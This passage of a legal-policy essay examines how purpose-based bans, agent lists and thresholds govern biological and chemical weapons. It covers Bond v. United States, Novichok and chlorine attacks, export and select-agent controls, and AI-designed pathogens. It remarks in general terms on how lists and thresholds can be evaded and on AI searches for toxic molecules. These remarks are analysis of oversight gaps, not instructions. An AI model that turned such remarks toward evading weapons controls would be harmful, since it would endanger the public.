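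In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the American constitution leaves the punishment of ordinary local crime mainly to the states, so courts do not assume that Congress meant to take over that job unless it clearly said so. He concluded that section 229 was not clear enough, because its definitions were so broad that taking them literally gave absurd results. He gave the example of a parent who is tired of children never cleaning the goldfish tank and considers poisoning the fish with vinegar, and who would possess a chemical weapon on the government's reading.

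Roberts used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to decide what the statute covered, and reasoned that few people would use the phrase for what Bond did. He added that the law could still apply to assassination, terrorism and acts with the potential to cause mass suffering.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the majority had rewritten the statute. He wrote that it was "clear beyond doubt that it covers what Bond did", because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose the law did not permit. All three would still have overturned the conviction, because they thought the Constitution did not let a treaty give Congress the power to punish such a local crime.

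Scalia has the better reading of the words, because Congress defined a chemical weapon at length and courts normally apply a statutory definition even when it departs from everyday speech. Roberts better explains what Congress was trying to do. The text covers more than Congress was aiming at because the drafters wanted a definition that would include any new weapon. They covered every harmful chemical and relied on purpose to exclude innocent uses. A definition that broad also covers cases nobody had in mind, such as a jealous neighbour using poison.

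The Court's remedy relies on ordinary meaning, which depends on the weapons people already know about. It therefore works worst for an unfamiliar weapon made from unremarkable materials, which is what a purpose test is supposed to catch. The majority reduced this problem by keeping terrorism and mass harm within the statute. Its reasoning also rests on the division of power between the federal government and the states, which gives British or Irish courts no reason to follow it.

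So far Bond has done little to narrow the biological statute. In 2014 Cheng Le, a New Yorker, tried to buy ricin on the dark web from an undercover FBI agent. The agent sent a fake dose to a rented mailbox, and police arrested Le after he collected it. A jury convicted him of attempting to possess a toxin for use as a weapon, and he received 16 years in prison. On appeal he argued that section 175, like section 229, should not reach a local poisoning. The appeals court rejected the comparison and upheld the conviction in United States v. Le (2018). Levenderis had lost a similar argument three years earlier. Both cases were easier than Bond's because ricin has few everyday uses and most people would recognise it as a poison weapon.

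Legislatures can also limit a broad ban themselves. Section 175(b) exempts agents and toxins in their natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted, so a gardener can legally keep a castor plant. In England and Wales, most prosecutions under the 1974 Act need the Attorney General's consent, which should keep out trivial cases. But that safeguard depends on one official's judgement, and scientists cannot learn from it in advance what the law allows.

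### Fair notice to scientists

People are supposed to be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids. A researcher can check whether an organism is on a list, but under section 175(b) she has to predict whether a jury would find the type and quantity "reasonably justified". Scalia made a related complaint in Bond, writing that no one should have to "ponder the totality of the circumstances" to find out whether his conduct is a felony.

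The uncertainty is modest for most laboratories, since a hospital that keeps reference cultures, for example, clearly has a peaceful purpose. People with unusual reasons for holding microbes face more of it. In 2004 the FBI began a bioterrorism investigation of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, after emergency workers saw laboratory equipment in his home. He used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. A grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the cultures, but never charged him under section 175. A judge dismissed the fraud case in 2008. The purpose test arguably worked, because art is a peaceful purpose and nobody prosecuted him for a weapon, but he spent almost four years under investigation or indictment.

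The British rule for companies is harsher still, because a director can be guilty of the company's offence if it is attributable to his negligence. The maximum sentence is again life imprisonment. A legislature that wanted to soften this rule could borrow the Harvard Sussex draft treaty's defence for people who reasonably believed their work was lawful.

A purpose-based ban is worded too generally to give scientists clear notice of what is legal, but licences provide much of that notice. When a regulator approves a laboratory to hold an agent for a stated project, the laboratory learns before starting that an official accepts the purpose. The application also creates a dated record of that purpose, which is better evidence than an explanation given after an arrest. Most such licensing depends on lists of named agents, so it helps less with unlisted organisms. A licence also does not excuse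 a scientist who grows the agent for another purpose.

Guidance can reach people whose work needs no licence. Krasny describes biosafety guidance, codes of conduct and teaching materials that explain scientists' legal duties, and cites the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for such codes that a Chinese and an American university developed together. Companies can also build checks into their procedures. According to UNODA, the logistics firm DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens all shipments, customers and vendors, including against sanctions lists. None of this binds a court, but a scientist who has followed published guidance and kept records of why each culture was needed will find it much easier to show a jury that the work was reasonable.

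## Does the ban cover synthetic and AI-designed agents?

While a British judge or an American jury can decide what the treaty's words mean in a single case, the parties can settle the meaning for every state at once. At each Review Conference, they try to agree on a final declaration that goes through the treaty article by article, including how they interpret the ban in Article I. This is how they have applied a 1972 text to later techniques without amending it. The treaty's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, keeps an updated compilation of these interpretations, according to *Biological Weapons*, a page from the UN disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD).

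### What the parties have agreed

In 1986 the parties agreed that toxins include "synthetically produced analogues", meaning laboratory-made counterparts of natural poisons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, they confirmed in 1996 that using biological weapons violates the treaty, although Article I does not mention use. They also declared that Article I applies to genetic engineering and to any application of genome studies.

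In their 2006 declaration (reprinted in United Nations, 2011), the parties described the Convention as "comprehensive in its scope" and said it covers all agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", as well as their components. In Article I, the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" comes straight after "toxins", so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to microbes. The 2006 wording makes that argument very hard to defend.

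Diplomats usually describe these understandings as politically binding. No state ratifies a declaration, but it still has some legal weight, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, concluded that such an agreement "may, but need not, be legally binding", but it must rest on a common understanding that the parties know about and accept. Its weight depends partly on how clear and specific it is, so the sentence on artificially created agents should have considerable weight.

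The parties have no agreement on a point while their positions on it conflict. Denmark and the Netherlands, for example, took a conflicting position by saying that the treaty does not cover insects. An understanding also cannot make the treaty cover whatever the parties would like, because changing the text requires an amendment.

The parties adopt declarations by consensus, which they failed to reach in 2022. A committee of the Ninth Review Conference held eleven meetings on the treaty's articles without agreeing on a text, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). The last agreed declaration on Article I therefore dates from 2016, well before the current generation of AI tools for biology.

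### Synthetic viruses, gene drives and mirror organisms

A virus built from synthetic DNA is the easiest case. Researchers first made one, a poliovirus, in work published in 2002, and it was plainly an "artificially created" agent. Its synthetic origin does not make it unlawful, and the usual test of type, quantity and purpose applies. Because the 2006 understanding includes components, a weapons programme could not avoid the ban by storing a virus in separate pieces.

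It is harder to say whether the treaty covers gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change engineered to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so that it spreads through a wild population. Scientists hope to use them against mosquitoes that carry malaria, but a hostile state might target the insects that pollinate a rival's crops. Bijl and colleagues argue that the treaty covers the hostile use of gene drives because they still rely on biological agents. This argument doesn't settle the question, because insects are among the most likely carriers of a drive, and Bijl and colleagues also report disagreement over whether the treaty covers insects.

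One way around this is to treat the engineered DNA as the agent and the insect as its carrier. A draft declaration published by the Acronym Institute, apparently from the 2001 Review Conference, would have extended the ban on delivery equipment to "transmission by means of vectors of biological origin", but that conference adjourned without adopting a declaration.

The quantity test also works badly for gene drives. A gene drive spreads by itself, so an attacker might need only a modest number of insects, and a malaria project could easily hold more than that.

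Mirror organisms are still hypothetical. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror organism would be a cell built from the opposite forms. Bijl and colleagues think the treaty would cover its hostile use, which seems right, since a cell that lives and replicates is a biological agent whichever form its molecules take.

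The ban might not cover a mirror organism made for peaceful reasons. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them. A laboratory that made them out of scientific curiosity would be reckless, but it could claim a peaceful purpose. The best argument against it under Article I is that drug developers can make mirror molecules by chemical synthesis, so no peaceful purpose requires a mirror cell that can reproduce. That argument might fail, because the criterion targets weapons and was never meant to prevent accidents.

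The ban's coverage is uncertain when a harmful agent is neither alive nor a toxin. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) describes synthetic structures that are inspired by DNA but are not any known natural nucleic acid, and that might directly attack the immune or nervous system. Filippa Lentzos, who wrote that part of the study, thinks the Biological Weapons Convention's coverage is less clear here, although its intent to prohibit such harm is "beyond doubt". A government that wanted to read the text narrowly might give that intent little weight. But the Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the problem, because it has its own general purpose criterion and its definition of a toxic chemical includes non-living molecules that harm people through their chemical action on the body.

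### Agents designed with AI

If a laboratory makes an artificial agent, Article I applies in the same way whether a person or an AI system designed it. A poisonous protein designed with AI is probably a toxin, at least if living cells can produce it or it resembles a natural toxin. If it is not a toxin, the Chemical Weapons Convention should cover it.

AI makes it harder to judge why someone holds an agent. An inspector knows roughly what a vaccine plant does with anthrax because scientists have studied the disease for well over a century, but a newly designed pathogen has no record of medical use. The missing record ought to count against the holder, who has to explain why anyone needs an organism that did not exist before.

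States that make AI-designed agents will usually say the work is for defence. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) point out in *Redefining Biological Weapons* that the tools for defending against a theoretical AI-designed pathogen could also create it. Susan Wright's test, which requires evidence that a threat exists before anyone builds the organism to study it, would rule out much of this work. Supporters could reply that AI shortens the time between a design and a real threat, so waiting for evidence has become more dangerous. That is a fair point, but every state could use it to justify making new pathogens.

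### Data, software, models and cloud laboratories

Reinhold and colleagues describe how a drug-development company preparing for a conference in 2021 used its own AI software to search for molecules as toxic as the nerve agent VX. The company did this as a thought experiment and did not make the molecules. A similar exercise with biological toxins would also produce only computer files, and it is much less clear whether the BWC covers those.

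The same doubt applies to sequence data, the digital record of an organism's genetic code. Bajema and Zarka (2025) explain in *Revolution or Evolution* that biotechnology companies can turn a pathogen's genome into a file that people can store, process and share over networks. The doubt also applies to design software, AI models and cloud laboratories, which are automated facilities where customers order experiments over the internet. Giordano argues that such "intangible transfers" have outpaced the treaty's language.

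Article I's paragraph on agents and toxins is hard to apply to a file that describes a virus. The file is not itself a virus, and calling it a "component" of one would stretch the word a long way. Lentzos also thinks that some harmful uses of genetic data, such as surveillance or coercion, are probably outside the treaty. They can harm people without anyone making or releasing an agent.

A better argument relies on the paragraph that bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery". Software could perhaps count as equipment, although the negotiators presumably had physical objects in mind. But the equipment must be "designed to use" agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A program that controls the release of an agent from a weapon would meet this condition, but an AI model that answers biology questions or proposes protein structures would not, because it helps people make things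 and cannot use them on anyone. The argument that the Bacchus germ factory was banned equipment had the same weakness. Most AI models also have many peaceful uses, so they would not count as banned equipment under the test the United States proposed in its dispute with Switzerland.

A state may still breach Article I by using lawful software to develop a biological weapon, because the article bans development by any method. If a government uses an AI model to design an agent for a weapon, it has arguably started developing the weapon before anyone makes a physical sample, and the design file would be evidence against it. The government could answer that it was only doing research, which the treaty does not mention. The hostile purpose matters more than the stage of the work, but outsiders would struggle to prove that purpose from the file alone.

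Article III contains two bans. One forbids transferring the items "specified in article I" to anyone, so it does not cover software that Article I leaves out. The other forbids helping any state, group of states or international organisation "in any way" to acquire those items. Giving sequence data, a trained model or time in a cloud laboratory to another country's weapons programme could therefore violate this second ban, even though none of these is a banned item.

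The ban on assistance does not name terrorist groups as recipients, although Resolution 1540 separately forbids states to support non-state actors who seek such weapons. Article III also does not specify whether a state must know what the recipient intends. If publishing a generally useful AI model counted as assistance, publishing a microbiology textbook might too. That would conflict with Article X, which encourages the exchange of scientific information, and with the parties' 2006 statement that nobody should use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of knowledge and technology. The sensible reading is that assistance requires some real connection to a weapons programme.

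Article IV gives the strongest basis for controlling AI models, because it obliges governments to prevent the development of biological weapons but lets them choose how. The treaty does not ban AI models or cloud laboratories, but if these make it much easier to build a weapon, a government may have to regulate them to meet its duty under Article IV. The same reasoning justifies screening DNA orders.

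| Item | Use that the treaty permits | Use that would probably breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence data | A public database stores a virus's genome for vaccine research | A government sends the genome to another state's weapons programme |
| Design software | A company designs a new enzyme | A military laboratory designs a toxin for a weapon |
| AI model | A student asks a chatbot how vaccines work | A government uses a model to solve problems in its weapons programme |
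| Cloud laboratory | A customer orders a protein for a drug trial | A government knowingly lets the laboratory make an agent for a customer with no peaceful reason to have it |

Article IV does not specify which AI models a government should test, or what it should do if a test finds a dangerous ability. States could therefore adopt very different rules and all claim to comply. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), endorsed by organisations from countries including China, the United States, Russia and India, treats these choices as national ones. It recommends that governments require safety tests for high-priority risks, and consider limiting access to the weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. For the BWC itself, it proposes strengthening the norm against biological weapons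 and considering a source of expert advice for the parties, but it does not propose an agreed interpretation of Article IV.

### Should the parties widen the definition?

NTI published two conflicting answers in 2025. Bijl and colleagues argue that the treaty already covers AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and language models that make weapons easier to develop, because it focuses on purpose and these threats still involve biological agents. They would keep the treaty's definition and find better ways to apply it. Borkar and colleagues think the definition focuses too much on disease and want the parties to adopt new wording.

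Bijl and colleagues are right about the weapons but too quick to extend their conclusion to the tools. A pathogen made with a language model's help is a biological agent, but that does not mean the treaty covers the model. As Giordano writes, the treaty can condemn malicious products "while remaining silent about the up-range activities that enable them".

Borkar and colleagues are most persuasive on microbes that destroy materials. They warn that scientists could engineer bacteria to corrode steel pipes and concrete sewers faster than natural bacteria already do. In 2018 a student team from Bielefeld set out to engineer bacteria that would recover copper from electronic waste, and recognised that someone could misuse such microbes against working electronics. The proposed definition of a biological agent would add harm to "inanimate entities", including materials and information infrastructure.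 Article I may already cover material-eating microbes, but the 2006 declaration mentions humans, animals and plants but not materials, so an agreed sentence covering materials would be useful.

The paper's case on cyberattacks is weaker. In one scenario, an attacker hacks a DNA synthesis company and changes an order so that its machine produces the code for a toxin. The existing treaty already covers a toxin made this way, "whatever" its method of production. In another scenario, an attack deprives people of a vital biological product. In 2017 the NotPetya malware halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months and caused more than $1.3 billion in damage. Borkar and colleagues would extend the definition of a biological weapon to code designed to disrupt such production for hostile purposes, but nobody in that scenario makes or releases a biological agent. Calling the code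 a biological weapon would repeat the problem in Bond v. United States, where a broad definition of "chemical weapon" covered conduct that few people would describe that way.

Their wording would also miss most of the AI models that cause concern. It covers computer code designed to enable the production or use of biological agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A company that builds a general-purpose model does not design it for that purpose, even if a customer later misuses it.

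Proposing a wider definition also carries a legal risk. The International Law Commission cites an arbitration in which a company, Plama, relied on an investment treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus. The two states had once tried and failed to revise the treaty's provisions on settling disputes, and the tribunal inferred that they had not thought the existing text covered the point at issue. If an amendment to the BWC were rejected, a state accused of preparing microbes to attack pipelines could likewise argue that the parties had not thought the existing text covered such microbes. The argument might fail, since the tribunal in the Beagle Channel dispute between Argentina and Chile gave failed negotiations little lasting importance. Still, the parties would be wiser to confirm that Article I already covers these microbes than to announce that they are adding them.

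Giordano proposes leaving Article I as it is and adding a "living" annex on biotechnology that the parties would review on a regular schedule. The annex would define shared terms for new techniques, such as gene drives and automated cycles of designing, building and testing organisms, and sort the techniques by risk. It could also set out what Article IV requires of governments that host AI developers or cloud laboratories, which would do more to control the tools than redefining a weapon would.

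The parties would still have to agree on the annex and each update. They would also need to state that it only gives examples, or a government could claim that any technique missing from it was allowed. Technical experts would have to draft the updates, perhaps through the scientific advisory mechanism. Its design was still under discussion in Geneva in August 2026, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

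## What do lists of agents add to a purpose-based ban?

The risk with Giordano's annex, that governments would treat anything missing from it as allowed, applies to any list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids this risk by using a purpose test to determine what is illegal and lists to determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories inspectors visit. Export controls and laboratory rules similarly use lists to determine who needs a licence.

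Lists give officials something they can check quickly to decide which laboratories and chemical plants deserve attention, since no government can investigate the purpose of every one. They are an imperfect guide to purpose, because people may hold listed agents for innocent reasons or use unlisted ones to build weapons.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention and publishes its text. Article II treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes, a condition similar to the BWC's. The permitted purposes are more specific than the BWC's and include industry, farming, research, medicine,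 protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to Article II, they identify chemicals for "the application of verification measures", so an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, explains that the schedules group chemicals roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. A fourth category covers factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

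| Category | What it covers | Yearly amount that makes a site open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals developed or used as weapons, with little or no other use | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Possible weapons and precursors with limited commercial use | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
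| Schedule 3 | Past weapons and precursors that industry uses in large quantities | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Every party must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities each year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Plants that handle Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals must file declarations at lower amounts than those in the table. The inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so some plants file reports without being open to routine inspection. In the fourth category both thresholds are normally 200 tonnes, but a plant must declare an unlisted organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine once it makes more than 30 tonnes.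 These thresholds only determine who has to report or receive inspectors, and a company that stays below them is still banned from making a weapon. Some AI laws similarly use the amount of computation behind a model to decide which developers have extra duties.

For a routine inspection, the OPCW usually sends two to four inspectors. After the company briefs them on the site, they examine the plant and compare its records with the declaration. They also look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and for signs that someone has diverted scheduled chemicals to a prohibited use. The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose sites, based on the risk each one poses and the date of its last inspection. In Britain, it has inspected each Schedule 2 site every three to four years on average.

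Plants in the fourth category are open to inspection because their equipment could also produce toxic chemicals. Capability is a reasonable basis for inspecting a plant, even though it is a poor basis for a ban. A state with more specific suspicions can request a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. No state had requested one when the British government wrote its guide.

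The OPCW also oversees the destruction of old stockpiles. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last of the 72,304 metric tons that the parties had declared, according to Costanzi (2023), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*.

The schedules mainly trigger declarations and inspections, but in a few places they also limit how chemicals may be held or used. States may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no more than one tonne in total. A scheduled chemical also cannot count as a riot control agent, which police might otherwise be allowed to use. Scheduling a chemical can therefore tighten the rules for it, but an unscheduled chemical is still banned as a weapon. Ricin and saxitoxin, both on Schedule 1, are toxins that the BWC also covers.

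### Novichok agents

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. British investigators identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. In late June Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later.

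The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes the poison as "a toxic chemical that is unscheduled". *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) points out that using it was still illegal, because the treaty bans any use of a chemical's toxicity to harm people intentionally. Britain accused Russia of the attack and Russia denied any involvement, so they were arguing about who was responsible, not about the legal status of an unlisted nerve agent.

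Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations because naming them could have exposed intelligence sources and publicised a new class of nerve agents. Updating the list faster would not solve this problem, because a public list reveals what the governments that wrote it know. The purpose test let governments ban the agents without naming them.

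After Salisbury, the parties changed the schedules for the first time. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two broad families of Novichok agents on 16 October 2018. Russia's rival proposal defined these families much more narrowly but added other chemicals. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) cites an estimate that the joint proposal covered about 300 billion possible molecules, even without counting some variants. Critics objected that some of these might not be very toxic. But a weapons maker may be able to avoid a narrow entry by using a close relative of the listed chemical, so Costanzi and Koblentz prefer broad families.

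The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. It would have become final if no party had objected within 90 days, but Russia objected, so the decision passed to the annual conference of all parties. Russia later dropped the most disputed part of its own proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

Changes to the schedules bind every party 180 days after formal notification, and no state has to ratify them (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). This is an advantage over the BWC's amendment procedure. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

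Adding the agents to Schedule 1 meant that governments had to declare facilities that made them and accept inspections there. Laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes were exempt, as were facilities that no longer existed. In April 2018 Russia announced it would demolish the chemical weapons centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say they developed the Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz note that if the demolition finished before June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

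In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted Novichok. Its structure had features of two of the new entries but matched neither. That April, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that the amendment left out a related family of agents and urged the parties to add it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* argues that broader entries would make verification and export control easier, although the treaty already prohibits all Novichoks.

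Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. He also points out that entries covering whole families of molecules are hard to use, because the officials who implement the treaty often lack the chemistry to tell whether a molecule fits the description. The list then loses some of its main advantage, that people without specialist knowledge can apply it. Kelle wanted the parties to reaffirm the purpose test at their 2023 review conference, but that meeting ended without an agreed final document.

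An earlier listing probably would not have prevented either poisoning. Routine inspectors visit the facilities that governments declare, and a government running a secret assassination programme would be unlikely to declare its laboratory. Listing the agents would mainly have made possessing them harder to explain, because Schedule 1 chemicals have few permitted uses.

### Chlorine

Novichoks have no known peaceful use, but water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine and factories use it to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and because it is not an organic chemical, making it does not bring a plant into the fourth category either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb On Town* explains that chlorine itself is not internationally banned, but using it in armed conflict is.

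Chlorine could arguably have gone on Schedule 3. Armies used it in the First World War, as they did phosgene, which is on that schedule and also has large industrial uses. But so many businesses handle chlorine that declarations would probably have produced a lot of paperwork and little useful information about weapons.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but investigators later found that its air force had attacked towns with chlorine. In January 2023 an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023). In January 2026 the team reached a similar conclusion about an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. It found that a military helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder,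 which burst about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the team identified and affected dozens more.

To show this, the investigators had to establish not only that chlorine was present but also how the cylinder got there and who controlled the helicopter. They assessed 53 witness statements, more than 15,600 files and data from 13 samples, and used satellite images and computer models. They also examined whether someone could have staged the scene. The Syrian government that took over after December 2024 gave them full access to the country, which the previous one had never done. Even so, the team cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty, because its mandate is to establish facts.

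The purpose test made it possible to treat an ordinary industrial gas as a weapon, but investigators did not finish applying it to the attack on Kafr Zeita until more than nine years later. Listing chlorine would not have shortened their work much, because nobody disputes that Syria could lawfully own it, and purpose is hard to prove for a common substance whether or not it is listed.

### The Australia Group's export lists

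The BWC has no lists of agents, so governments have drawn up their own outside it. The most widely used international ones come from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. The group first met in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons partly with materials from Western companies and used them against Iran. It added biological items in the early 1990s.

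The Australia Group's biological lists cover pathogens that affect people, animals and plants, as well as toxins and equipment such as fermenters and freeze-dryers. Members agree to require a licence before anyone exports a listed item. An official then judges each export by its buyer and purpose, rather than refusing it automatically. The lists exempt pathogens in the form of a vaccine. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law. Smith and colleagues describe the group's lists and guidelines as a practical supplement to the BWC's ban on transfers (Article III) and to Resolution 1540.

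A buyer could avoid such a list by ordering a slightly different item. Since 2002 the group's guidelines have therefore also required members to have catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods. If a government warns an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for a chemical or biological weapon, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must tell the government. For example, if a firm with no apparent research business ordered laboratory equipment just below the listed size, the government could use the catch-all to stop the sale.

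The catch-all restores a purpose test to a system built on lists, but it works only if someone suspects the buyer. A customs officer can check a shipping document against a list in minutes, while suspicion usually requires intelligence reports or an alert salesperson. Listed items are also becoming harder to check. Smith and colleagues report that there are more controlled transfers than before, particularly of software and technology, and that companies and universities are considering AI tools to classify products and screen buyers.

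Some developing countries have long argued that the group restricts trade that Article X of the BWC encourages, and that a club of exporters should not decide who receives technology. India criticised the group for years but joined it in 2018. The complaint has some merit, since countries outside the group have no vote on lists that affect what they can buy. But Article III also obliges every exporter to keep weapons materials from reaching a weapons programme, and it contains no list to help them do so.

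### The American select agent rules

Export lists do little to stop a buyer in the same country as the seller. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man, ordered plague bacteria by mail from an American culture collection by claiming to represent a laboratory. Owning the bacteria was not a crime in itself, and proving that he wanted a weapon would have been difficult. Prosecutors charged him with fraud instead.

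Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. It went further after the anthrax letters of 2001, and anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed "select agent" must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors examine the laboratory's security and records.

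Possessing a select agent without the required registration is punishable by up to five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove a hostile purpose. They could have used this offence against Harris. The separate, purpose-based offences in section 175 still apply to registered scientists and to unlisted agents.

The rules also exempt researchers who hold small amounts of a toxin. The teenager in Greater Manchester tried to buy 10 milligrams of abrin, which is far below the American threshold. An American who bought that amount to poison someone would still be guilty under section 175. As in the chemical treaty, the threshold determines who must register and has no effect on what counts as a weapon.

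Lists can also lead to convictions of people with plainly peaceful purposes. In 2003 a Texas jury convicted the plague researcher Thomas Butler of exporting plague bacteria to a colleague in Tanzania without a licence, along with many unrelated financial charges. Nobody accused him of making a weapon. He would have had a strong defence under a purpose test, but the export rule required a licence for listed organisms whatever the purpose.

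### How long it takes to add an agent

For the American list, officials consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The law requires them to review the list at least every two years, and they normally publish proposed changes for comment. New entries on the Australia Group's list require consensus among its members, and each member then changes its own export rules.

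Adding a pathogen to a list can take weeks or years. In October 2005, within weeks of scientists announcing that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, American officials made it a select agent through a rule that took effect before the public could comment. They did not list the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak until 2012. The Australia Group agreed to add the MERS coronavirus in 2020, eight years after doctors first identified it.

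These delays may have done little harm. SARS and MERS were dangerous mainly as natural diseases, and officials had reasons not to burden the laboratories studying them. The purpose-based ban also covered both viruses from the start. But during those years a US laboratory could hold the SARS virus without registering as a select agent laboratory, so the authorities knew less about who had it.

### Why the BWC's parties could not agree on lists

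The parties to the BWC tried to add lists to it between 1995 and 2001, when they negotiated over a protocol to strengthen it. Negotiators had a mandate to consider "definitions of terms and objective criteria", including lists of agents and threshold quantities, where relevant to specific measures.

Russia wanted agreed definitions of the treaty's main terms, lists of agents, and threshold quantities. It argued that inspectors could not check compliance objectively unless the parties agreed on what the terms meant and how much of an agent was allowed. Goldblat's complaint about Article I was similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed only a few years earlier, also suggested that a purpose test could work alongside definitions and numerical thresholds.

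Western governments in particular feared that defining a biological weapon or publishing a list of agents would narrow Article I, because a state could argue that anything outside the definition or list was lawful. A threshold might also imply permission to hold any amount below it, which is the "safe harbor" problem that the Harvard Sussex drafters wanted to avoid. Thresholds also work less well for biological agents than for chemicals, because someone with a few bacteria can quickly grow many more, so a stock below the threshold today could be far above it next week.

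The objections to thresholds are stronger than the objections to lists. Novichoks were missing from the chemical weapons schedules at the time of the Salisbury poisoning, but their absence did not become a defence for using one. This suggests that a list need not weaken a general ban if the treaty clearly separates the two. The chemical negotiators, however, wrote their purpose test and schedules together. Adding definitions to the Biological Weapons Convention after it had worked without them for more than twenty years would have been riskier, because lawyers could have treated them as evidence of what Article I had always meant.

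The chairman's draft of 2001 offered a compromise on lists. It used a list of agents to help decide which facilities had to declare themselves, but kept the general wording of Article I. The BWC would then have combined a general ban with a list in roughly the way the chemical treaty does, but the talks collapsed that year. The parties have never adopted a list of agents for the BWC as a whole.

### Comparing the three triggers

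A rule can also be functional, meaning that it depends on what an agent or experiment does. For example, it might cover any work expected to make a pathogen spread more easily, whatever the organism. A functional rule covers new organisms better than a list does, and checking compliance requires less knowledge of the holder's motives than a purpose test does. Its main difficulty is that scientists may not know what an experiment will produce until they have done it.

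| Trigger | Clarity | Durability | Ease of checking | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clear for a large stockpile or a germ bomb, but open to dispute for defensive research | High, since new agents need no new rule | Low, because it requires evidence about the holder and the work | Hard to evade by changing the agent, easier by inventing a peaceful reason |
| List | High for a named organism, lower for a broad family of chemicals | Low without regular updates | High when inspectors can identify the agent | Easy for someone who can use an unlisted agent |
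| Function | Moderate, because experts must agree on how to measure the dangerous property | Fairly high, until a new kind of danger appears | Moderate, because it may require tests or predictions | Harder than with a list, though a scientist can understate the expected result |

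## Can rules name dangerous functions instead of dangerous organisms?

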